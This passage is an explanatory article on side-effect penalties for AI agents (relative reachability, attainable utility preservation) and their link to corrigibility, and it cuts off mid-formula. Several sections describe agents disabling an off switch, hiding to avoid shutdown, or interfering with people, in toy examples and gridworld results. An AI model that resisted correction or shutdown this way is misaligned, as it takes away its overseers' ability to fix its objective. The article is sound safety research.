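# Keeping an agent's options open under changing objectives

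## An objective that will be corrected later

Designers usually give an AI agent a numerical objective, and the first version is often wrong. AI safety researchers who study side effects try to build agents that carry out their current task while keeping other goals achievable, so that the agents can still achieve a corrected objective later. Names for this approach include impact regularization, low-impact agency and conservative agency.

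*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robotic assistant in a factory. The designers give the robot a mistaken reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing it might do, and the robot breaks an expensive machine by following it. The designers correct the reward function immediately, but the machine is still broken. If the correct objective was to make parts on that machine, the robot can no longer pursue it. Breaking the machine is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the designers did not want.

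The same problem now arises in software. A user can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent with access to tools acts on its errors. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleted records, submitted forms, sent messages and completed payments among the actions such an agent may be unable to undo.

### Reward specification as a repeated game

Reward functions are hard to write partly because they have to cover far more than the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a component for the task and a component for how the agent should treat its surroundings. The task component is relatively easy to write, because the designer built the agent with that task in mind. The component for the surroundings would have to mention everything that should stay as it is, and the agent gives no weight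 to anything the designer leaves out. Designers therefore revise the reward function several times, and even the last version may fail in a new situation.

An objective may need to change because the designer specified it wrongly, because training failed to instil a goal that the designer specified properly, or because people came to want something else. As an example of wrong specification, Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes language models that became sycophantic because their developers optimized for user approval.

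Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli treat this process as a repeated game between the designers and the agent. In each round the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out how to maximize it and acts, and the designers then revise the function based on what they saw. The world does not reset between rounds, so damage from an early round persists. The aim is low regret over the whole game. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent received and the most it could have received, both measured by the correct reward function, which has not yet been written down.

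*Conservative Agency* argues that an agent can protect its ability to pursue an objective it does not know, because serious mistakes rarely damage only one objective. Spilled paint gets in the way of every objective that involves a clean floor. Breaking the expensive machine, which can make many kinds of widgets, sets back every objective that involves any of them. The correct objective is probably among those affected, so an agent that keeps arbitrary objectives achievable by avoiding such mistakes will often keep the correct one achievable too.

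This argument depends on the empirical assumption that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others. Turner and colleagues found some support for this in small simulated worlds, where five randomly generated goals were enough to steer an agent away from a side effect that none of the five described. They would have expected to need an enormous number of goals if the goals had been unrelated. Whatever goals are chosen, the argument does not cover harms that leave the agent's later options almost untouched. If the robot causes a worker an hour of pain and the worker recovers fully, every later goal may be as achievable as before, but the correct reward function would still count the pain.

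### The formal setting

Most of these proposals use a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. The notation below is enough to follow them.

- A Markov decision process is a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.
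- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value.
- The value function $V^{\pi}_R(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k R(s_k, a_k) \mid s_0 = s\right]$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.
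- The optimal value $V^{*}_R(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_R(s)$ is the most that any policy could obtain from $s$. Work on side effects also calls it the attainable utility of the goal $R$.
- The optimal Q-function $Q^{*}_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_R(s')\right]$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally from the next state $s'$ onwards.
- The no-op $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, so $Q^{*}_R(s,\varnothing)$ is what the agent could still achieve after sitting out one step.

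In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching rewards sooner, and an agent with a small enough $\gamma$ considers only its immediate reward.

The formalism treats a reward function as the agent's goal. This is exactly right for an agent that computes an optimal policy, but less reliable for one trained with reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) use this convention in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* but warn that it can mislead, because reward in training may be better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to the reward.

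Their paper gives the repeated game an exact form, reduced to a single correction. The designer knows the true reward function, while the agent has only a probability distribution over candidates. At some random step $t$, whose timing the agent cannot influence, the designer reveals the true function, and the agent maximizes it from then on. What remains to be settled is how the agent should behave before $t$. Up to a constant factor, its best policy maximizes

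$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar{V}^{*}(s_t)\right],$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the candidate reward functions and $\bar{V}^{*}$ is the average of their attainable utilities. The sum rewards the agent for doing well by the current best guess. The last term rewards it for being, when the correction arrives, in a state from which it can do well by many of the candidates.

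The balance between the two depends on when the correction is likely to come. Suppose it has a fixed probability $p$ of arriving at each step. The problem then reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward $(1-p)\bar{R}(s) + p\bar{V}^{*}(s)$ and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. A high $p$ puts most of the weight on keeping options open. If the correction is put off indefinitely, the agent can do no better than maximize its best guess of the reward.

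### The general form of a penalty

A designer who could write down the right distribution over candidate objectives could use that result directly. In practice the distribution is about as hard to specify as the objective itself, and most proposals use a penalty in its place. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give a general form that covers most of them:

$$R'(s_t) = R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

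Here $R$ is the primary reward, the agent's possibly mistaken reward function for its current task. The default, or baseline, $b_t$ is the state the world would be in at step $t$ under some reference course of events, usually one in which the agent does nothing. The deviation measure $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the default, and the penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much that distance counts. The agent maximizes $R'$ instead of $R$. Proposals differ over whether "doing nothing" starts at the beginning or at the present step, and whether $d$ counts lost states or compares attainable utilities.

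Suppose a robot can take two routes across a room. The direct route earns a reward of 1.0 but knocks over a lamp, a deviation of 0.4, while the detour earns 0.9 and disturbs nothing. The direct route scores $1.0 - 0.4\lambda$, so the robot takes the detour once $\lambda$ is above 0.25. With $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the lamp, and with a very large $\lambda$ it may refuse any task that changes anything. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggest reading $\lambda$, loosely, as the designers' belief about how wrong $R$ might be.

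The case for penalizing change is that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to make things worse than better. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe the penalty as a coarse approximation to the part of the reward that the designer left out. How coarse it is depends heavily on $d$. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that every action rearranges the world at the level of atoms, so a useful measure has to pick out the few changes that people care about. They add that the agent needs a model good enough to predict what would happen if it acted and if it didn't.

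This form is still in use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) select an agent's actions by its own utility minus $\lambda$ times the deviation from a cautious default action. They use scores from a group of overseers in place of attainable utilities.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested whether a penalty of this kind helps in the game with a delayed correction. They used two small grid worlds, with the correction at step 10 of 20. They compared an ordinary agent, which maximized only the primary reward, with an agent that was also penalized for changing its attainable utility on 20 random goals. They then scored both agents on 1,000 other random reward functions, each standing in for the true objective.

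In a world where the ordinary agent irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner, the penalized agent did better on 780 of the 1,000 objectives, and its average advantage across all 1,000 was 15.59 points. In a world where the ordinary agent bumps into a pacing person, the penalized agent did better on only 493. The median difference was −0.03 and the mean was 1.22, so a minority of large gains raised the average. The authors could not explain why the results differed so much between the two worlds.

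They also tried an objective that pays 1 for being at the goal and takes away 2 for the side effect. The penalized agent led by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other, but this is weak evidence because its designers had built the penalty to pass these cases. The reversed objective gives stronger evidence. The penalized agent fell behind by only 2 and 20 points on it, so its caution would have lost it few points even if the designers had later reversed the objective. None of this proves that the penalty is the right solution to the game, and the paper does not derive any existing penalty from its theorem.

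### Accepting the correction

The repeated game assumes that the correction takes effect. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorized people correct it, change its objective or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term, also requires that the agent not deceive its programmers, that it repair or at least report a broken safety measure, and that any agents it creates be corrigible too.

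Ordinary maximizers do not have this property by default. An agent that maximizes $R$ will usually get more of $R$ if it keeps maximizing $R$ than if someone replaces $R$ with a different function, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Soares and colleagues stress that this is true even if the agent knows its programmers meant something else.

Keeping options open does not remove that reason and can add to it, because an agent has more options if nobody can switch it off. The 2022 analysis avoids the issue by assuming that the agent cannot affect when the correction arrives, and warns that an agent sharing a world with people might use its abilities to block them. Corrigibility alone is not enough either, because the factory robot could accept its new reward function without resistance and still have no machine to work with. Some researchers therefore build acceptance of change into the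 objective itself, while others hope that a well-chosen penalty will discourage resistance along with other large effects.

### Two vases and an off switch

A small example lets us compare the main proposals with simple arithmetic. An agent works in a room with two vases and has an off switch. The world has five states: both vases intact, only the first intact, only the second intact, neither intact, and agent off. Broken vases stay broken. A running agent can break a vase or switch itself off, and once off, it stays off.

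| Present state | States the agent can still reach | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | All five | 5 |
| Only the first intact | Only the first intact, neither intact, off | 3 |
| Only the second intact | Only the second intact, neither intact, off | 3 |
| Neither intact | Neither intact, off | 2 |
| Agent off | Off | 1 |

Each state counts as reachable from itself, since the agent can stay where it is. The off state is an absorbing state in reinforcement learning terms. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives such a state a value of zero, because no reward follows it. The example instead counts "be off" as a goal like any other, so the last row shows 1 and not 0. It also has only one off state, so it does not record which vases were intact when the agent stopped.

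The example ignores discounting. A goal is worth 1 if the agent can reach it and 0 if it cannot, however many steps it takes. There is one goal for each state, so the number in the last column is also the agent's total attainable utility across the five goals.

Four events serve as test cases. In each, the comparison is with what would have happened had the agent done nothing.

- (a) The agent breaks one vase. Had it done nothing, both would have stayed intact.
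- (b) The agent breaks both vases. Had it done nothing, both would have stayed intact.
- (c) The agent disables the off switch, and goes on running with both vases intact. Had it done nothing, somebody would have shut it down.
- (d) The agent blocks a person who is about to break a vase, and both vases stay intact. Had it done nothing, one would have been left.

Breaking vases is an ordinary side effect, and a sensible measure should treat two broken vases as worse than one. Disabling the switch is the kind of resistance that corrigibility rules out. It stops other people from turning the agent off, but the agent can still turn itself off, so all five states remain reachable. Blocking the person is harder to judge. Most people would welcome a robot that catches a falling vase, but the person may own the vase and want it gone. If the agent steps in only to keep its own score up, the literature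 calls this interference, and the agent's designers would not want to reward it.

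## Relative reachability and the loss of reachable states

Scoring the four events requires a default and a measure of deviation from it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built both from two older ideas. One compares the world with how it would have been without the AI. The other rewards an agent for being able to return to where it started. Each goes wrong on its own.

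### A world in which the AI never ran

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the objective $U = u - \mu I$, where $u$ is the utility from the task, $I$ measures the AI's impact, and $\mu$ corresponds to the penalty weight $\lambda$. They put an upper bound on $u$ but not on $I$, so that a large enough impact always outweighs success at the task.

Their default is a world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world some probability, they suppose that the AI turns on only if a signal gets through a wire (event $X$), and that the unstable gas around the wire has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. The AI compares the futures it expects given $X$ and given $\neg X$. Lindner and colleagues point out that this default differs slightly from later ones, in which the agent is present but does nothing, because an agent's mere presence can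 affect its surroundings.

To leave out changes at the level of atoms, Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world $w$ by a coarser list of values $V_w$. The list might have billions of entries, as unrelated as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

$$I = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

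An AI that took over the world's resources would change many of these values. But it should get almost no penalty if it happens to tip a close election by serving an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits, because it could not have predicted that result.

Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and they acknowledge several problems with their approach. A designer could start with $\mu$ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts. But the designer might lower it a million times with no effect, and the next reduction might skip the useful values and reach a dangerous one. There may be no useful values, because even the news that the AI had done something could change the world.

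Large effects that people want also count as impact. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a low-impact AI will not help deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking two such AIs where to aim a laser at the asteroid, with each giving one coordinate. Each AI assumes the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss regardless of its answer. This works only if neither AI can observe the other.

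Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes another problem with penalizing distance from the default outcome. Because distance is symmetric, an agent receives the same penalty for breaking a vase that would have survived as for saving a vase that would have broken. Most people would consider breaking the vase worse, partly because it can't be reversed.

### Rewards for being able to go back

Reversibility was already a concern in robot learning, where a robot that breaks something cannot continue its training. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) use the example of a helicopter learning to fly. They call a policy safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever somebody recalls the helicopter, it can return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.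 They therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check, and their method explored grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 squares.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together. The forward policy does the task, while the reset policy earns reward for reaching states that resemble the start. Before the forward policy acts, the algorithm checks the reset policy's estimated value for the proposed action. If the value is below a threshold, it cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half the manual resets.

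Krakovna and colleagues express this idea with a quantity called reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is the optimal value of a goal that pays 1 for getting to $y$:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor used only for reachability. An agent can compute it recursively, starting from $\mathrm{Reach}(y;y) = 1$:

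$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_{z} T(z \mid x,a)\,\mathrm{Reach}(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y.$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the number of steps no longer matters, and reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the state. In a deterministic environment, this is 1 if the state can be reached and 0 if it can't.

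The simplest penalty to build from this is unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state $s_t$ to the default state $b_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t, b_t) = 1 - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; b_t).$$

If the default is the starting state, this penalizes an agent for losing the ability to return to it. In the room with two vases, an agent gets the maximum penalty of 1 whether it breaks one vase or both. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first raises the penalty to 1, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing.

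Krakovna and colleagues call this insensitivity to magnitude, and it matters most when the task itself requires something irreversible. An agent that must break eggs to make an omelette can no longer return to the starting state after breaking the first egg, and from then on the penalty gives it no reason to be careful. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would receive the same penalty. Replacing the penalty with a strict rule against losing the starting state does not help, because the rule would forbid making the omelette however much somebody wants it.

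### Three defaults

Krakovna and colleagues treat the default and the deviation measure as separate choices, which lets them identify which one causes each kind of bad behaviour. The default causes interference and offsetting, while the measure causes insensitivity to magnitude, which changing the default does not remove.

The starting-state default sets $b_t = s_0$ throughout. It works when the agent is the only source of change, but it also penalizes the agent for changes that people make. In the Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square elsewhere. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the agent is penalized for losing states that were reachable from the start. It can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt. This is interference,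 since the task did not require the agent to touch the sushi.

The inaction default assumes that the agent has done nothing since the beginning. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent no longer has a reason to prevent it. The new problem is offsetting, in which the agent undoes the results of an earlier action to return to the default. In the Vase test, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a deviation, and the penalty recurs at every step while the vase survives. The agent does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on to break.

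Offsetting can be worse when the change is old. Naiff and Goel note that by the time the agent reverses a change, other people may have made decisions that rely on it.

The stepwise default, which Krakovna and colleagues take from Turner's work, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the default includes the safe vase. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it.

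In its plain form, this default misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is still intact, so there is no loss to penalize. When the vase breaks, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so the default also contains a broken vase and the agent again receives no penalty.

Inaction rollouts correct this. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would follow if it did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the default state. It then replaces each reachability with a weighted average over the predicted future:

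$$\overline{\mathrm{Reach}}(s;y) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \mathrm{Reach}(s^{(k)};y),$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state $k$ no-ops after $s$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two steps before the vase breaks carry 0.19 of the weight and everything afterwards carries 0.81. If the agent puts the vase on the belt, the average reachability of an intact vase is 0.19. If it had kept hold of the vase, the average would have been 1. The agent therefore gets a penalty for a loss of 0.81 at the moment it puts the vase down.

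The 2018 paper favours the stepwise default, but Krakovna later changed position, arguing on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent should sometimes undo its own actions, for instance by closing a door it had to open. Krakovna also attributed the offsetting in the Vase test partly to the test's reward, which the agent receives once for moving the vase. A reward for every step on which the vase is intact would have removed the agent's reason to break it.

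### Counting the states that were lost

Relative reachability makes the penalty sensitive to magnitude by considering every state, where unreachability considers only the default state. For each state, it asks how much harder that state is to reach than it would have been under the default, and it averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(b_t;y) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t;y),\, 0\big).$$

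The maximum with 0 means that only decreases count. A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing and cannot cancel a loss elsewhere.

The Box test, from an earlier DeepMind collection of small safety problems, shows how unreachability and relative reachability differ. A box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent return to the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and an agent penalized for it takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, because that route makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable.

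For the two vases and the off switch, ignoring discounting, the scores are as follows.

| Event | States reachable by default | States reachable after the event | States lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks one vase | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The agent breaks both vases | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| The agent disables the off switch | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent blocks a person who would break a vase | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

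The penalty is now larger for breaking two vases than for breaking one. It also depends on which states the agent can no longer reach, not just on how many it still can. Suppose the second vase would have broken by default, and the agent causes the first to break instead. Three states are reachable either way, but the agent can no longer reach the state with only the first vase intact, so the penalty is 0.2.

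When a person is about to break a vase, the agent's penalty is 0 whether or not it intervenes, so its choice depends only on the primary reward. With the starting state as the default, the agent would have incurred a penalty of 0.4 for letting the person go ahead. Changing the default removed that reason to interfere, but the new penalty does not discourage interference either. The agent will block the person if the primary reward is even slightly higher when the vase survives.

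The zero penalty for disabling the off switch is more worrying. By default the agent would be off and could reach only that state, so a running agent that can still turn itself off has lost no options relative to the default. The primary reward usually favours staying on, and the penalty does not counteract this. If the agent keeps comparing itself with inaction since the beginning, it can also break both vases without penalty, because the shut-down agent could not have reached the states that breaking them rules out. The stepwise default limits this damage because, once the switch no longer works, doing nothing for a step leaves both vases intact, and the penalty for breaking them is 0.6 again.

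### The gridworld comparison

Krakovna and colleagues combined the three defaults with unreachability, relative reachability and a measure based on attainable utility. They tested the combinations with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and updates it after each move. They ran the reachability measures with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and with no discounting. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they compared penalizing only decreases with penalizing any change. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

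A hidden performance function scored each agent 1 for the behaviour the designer really wanted and 0 for the bad behaviour. The table gives the results for the two reachability measures, using the decrease-only version of relative reachability.

| Test and measure | Starting-state default | Inaction default | Stepwise default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sushi, relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
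| Vase, either measure, discounted | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Vase, either measure, undiscounted | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Box, unreachability | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Box, relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests with the stepwise default. The undiscounted, decrease-only version of relative reachability also passed all three with the inaction default.

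An agent with no penalty did well on Sushi (0.8) and Vase (0.98) but scored 0 on Box, so only Box tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues designed Sushi and Vase to test whether a penalty itself causes bad behaviour.

With the starting-state default, unreachability passes Sushi because the agent cannot return to the exact starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always 1, and pushing the sushi away would not reduce it. That reason would not carry over to other settings. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, says unreachability passes "arguably, for the wrong reason".

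Discounting causes the failures on Vase. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so without discounting no state becomes unreachable and there is nothing to offset. With discounting, an agent holding an intact vase is a few steps further from the states with a broken one, and it incurs a small penalty for the delay. In the two-vase example, discounting with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ likewise raises the penalty for blocking the person from 0 to about 0.004. This small penalty recurs at every step under the inaction default, and an agent that has already collected its reward has no reason to keep incurring it. The versions that penalize any change also offset under this default, even without discounting, because saving the vase makes more states reachable.

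The researchers set the penalty weight in a way that made these tests easier to pass. For each penalty and each test, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer in practice would not have that score. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, the procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein considered unsafe. She said that a range of weights had worked on Box, but that it was unclear whether this would hold in more complex environments.

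### The off-switch test

Another test used a small world in which somebody will shut the agent down before it reaches its goal unless it first disables an off switch. With the inaction default, agents given the decrease-only version of relative reachability disabled the switch, with or without discounting, as would be suggested by the zero in the two-vase example, which discounting raises only to 0.002. Agents given the decrease-only version of attainable utility also disabled it. Agents given the versions that penalize any change left the switch alone, though those versions can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

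With the starting-state default, every version left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. This result is less certain than the others, because *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that a separate comparison for the attainable utility paper came out differently for this default. The two-vase example also suggests the opposite result, since it does not count disabling the switch as a loss, while shutdown removes four of the five states the agent could reach at the start. The agent would receive a penalty of 0.8 for accepting shutdown and none for preventing it.

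Krakovna and colleagues did not run the stepwise default in this world because their method for computing rollouts assumes no randomness. They also caution that the off-switch results do not carry over to a similar test where the interrupted agent is stuck in place and the episode continues.

### The cost of comparing every pair of states

Exact relative reachability requires computing how reachable every state is from every other state. A room with 20 vases, each intact or broken, has about a million arrangements and so about a trillion ordered pairs, even without counting the agent's position. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form is intractable beyond gridworlds. In the 2020 work, a closely related exact calculation ran out of memory on a grid puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

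In the experiments, the agent built up its table of reachability as it explored. It began by treating all states as unreachable from one another, and after each step it updated every pair of states that the step connected. An agent that learns this way does not know about most states at first, so it cannot yet count them as lost. The agent in the experiments also needed a perfect simulator to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing. Even with a perfect simulator, doing nothing would be a poor default in settings such as driving, where it can cause a crash.

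Krakovna and colleagues suggest computing the penalty over a smaller set of representative states. They also define a version for large worlds that gives partial credit of $e^{-\delta}$ if the agent can reach a state at distance $\delta$ from the target.

Either way, someone has to decide what counts as a state. A description that included the position of every air molecule would make almost any past state unreachable. Krakovna told AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still recording the differences that people care about. Even a harmless detail can change the penalty. Adding a lamp that the agent can turn on and off to the room with two vases increases the number of states from five to nine, and raises the penalty for breaking one vase from 0.40 to 0.44. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting the states so that losing an important one brings a larger penalty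 than losing a trivial one. People could help set the weights through feedback.

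## Attainable utility preservation and randomly chosen goals

Relative reachability needs so many comparisons because it treats every state as a goal. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by giving the agent a short list of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions used only to measure what it could still achieve. They penalized actions that changed the agent's attainable utility for those goals, and called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). Relative reachability is a special case of AUP with one goal per state, a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and a penalty only for decreases in attainable utility.

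### The penalty and its scale

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of auxiliary goals. It does not have to contain the correct objective. For each goal $R_i$, let $\Delta_i(s,a) = Q^{*}_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^{*}_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ be the difference that action $a$ makes in state $s$ to the agent's attainable utility for that goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the sum of these differences, ignoring their signs:

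$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left| \Delta_i(s,a) \right|.$$

Attainable utility preservation uses the stepwise default, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, so a gain in ability adds as much to it as a loss of the same size.

The raw number means little by itself. If a designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by ten, the best way to pursue each goal stays the same, but the penalty grows tenfold. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scaling term, usually the total attainable utility after doing nothing:

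$$\mathrm{Scale}(s) = \sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} Q^{*}_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

The agent then maximizes the combined reward

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}} = R - \lambda\, \frac{\mathrm{Penalty}}{\mathrm{Scale}},$$

with each term evaluated at the present state and action.

This scaling term requires positive auxiliary rewards because the total has to stay above zero. It is also still somewhat arbitrary, because adding a constant to every auxiliary reward raises the scale but not the penalty, which weakens the penalty's effect. A designer can avoid this by dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead. Neither choice normalizes the primary reward, so a designer who doubles $R$ has to double $\lambda$ to get the same behaviour.

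### Learning the goals and the task together

The agent can estimate the attainable utilities with Q-learning while it learns the task, so it does not need to know them in advance. After each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, it does the following.

1. For each auxiliary goal, it computes a target: the reward that goal gives for the move, plus the discounted value of the best action it knows in $s'$.
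2. It shifts its old estimate towards the target by a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate: $Q_{R_i}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a) + \alpha\left[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a') - Q_{R_i}(s,a)\right]$.
3. It uses the auxiliary estimates to work out the penalty, the scale and the combined reward $R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)$.
4. It updates the Q-values for the combined reward by the same rule, and chooses its actions from those.

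A single move updates the estimates for every goal. But the combined reward keeps shifting while the auxiliary estimates improve, so the usual proof that Q-learning converges does not apply directly.

Turner and colleagues prove convergence in stages. In a finite world, with standard conditions on exploration and learning rates, each auxiliary estimate converges to its true value. Each term of the penalty contains two estimates, so if every estimate is within $\epsilon / 2|\mathcal{R}|$ of its true value, the whole penalty is within $\epsilon$. The combined reward then converges too, as long as the scale stays above zero. An error in the reward can accumulate over later steps to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its size, which is 250 times at the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.996$. Because the error in the reward shrinks to zero, so does the error in the final Q-values. The theorem shows that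 the agent can learn to maximize the combined reward, and the experiments test whether that reward produces good behaviour.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable because its designers have to be able to correct its objective, though they would be happy for it to get better at the correct one. Suppose a factory robot predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing, but it could hide. A hidden robot can achieve more of almost any goal than one that is off, so a penalty for losses alone would be zero. If gains also count, hiding incurs a large penalty.

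The room with two vases shows the difference, again with one goal for each of the five states.

| Event | Goals attainable by default | Change | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks one vase | 5 | 2 lost | 0.4 |
| The agent breaks both vases | 5 | 3 lost | 0.6 |
| The agent disables the off switch | 1 | 4 gained | 4 |
| The agent blocks a person who would break a vase | 3 | 2 gained | 0.67 |

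The penalties for breaking vases are the same as under relative reachability, but the penalty for disabling the switch rises from 0 to 4. Suppose the agent would earn a task reward of 1 if it stayed on, and $\lambda$ is 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments. Disabling the switch is worth $1 - 0.67 \times 4 = -1.68$, while doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent accepts shutdown, as it would for any $\lambda$ above 0.25. The penalty also doesn't push the agent to switch itself off when nobody has asked it to, because it would lose four of its five goals and incur a penalty of 0.8.

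Blocking the person now carries a penalty as well, which discourages interference. But this penalty, 0.67, is larger than the one for breaking both vases, partly because the agent could achieve only three goals by default, so a gain of two is proportionally large. Such a penalty also discourages an agent from rescuing things, and if its task reward does not mention the vase, it will let the vase break.

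The justification for penalizing gains came after the design. *Conservative Agency* devotes one paragraph to the argument about shutdown, and Turner concedes in a later blog post, *Attainable Utility Preservation*, that there was no clear principled reason for penalizing gains when the idea first appeared in 2018. In the post, he argues more broadly that an objective can go wrong because the agent becomes less able to do the right thing, or because people become less able to get the agent to do it. Penalizing losses addresses the first problem, and penalizing gains addresses the second, since an agent often gains ability at other people's expense. Turner adds that an agent with these penalties will generally accept an off switch but may still manipulate people if it gains no power by doing so.

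The formal analysis of delayed correction does not support the absolute value. Turner and colleagues showed in 2022 that the best policy in that game also maximizes a reward with a default in it. Averaged over the candidate objectives, that reward is

$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_R(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V^{*}_R(s_i)\right],$$

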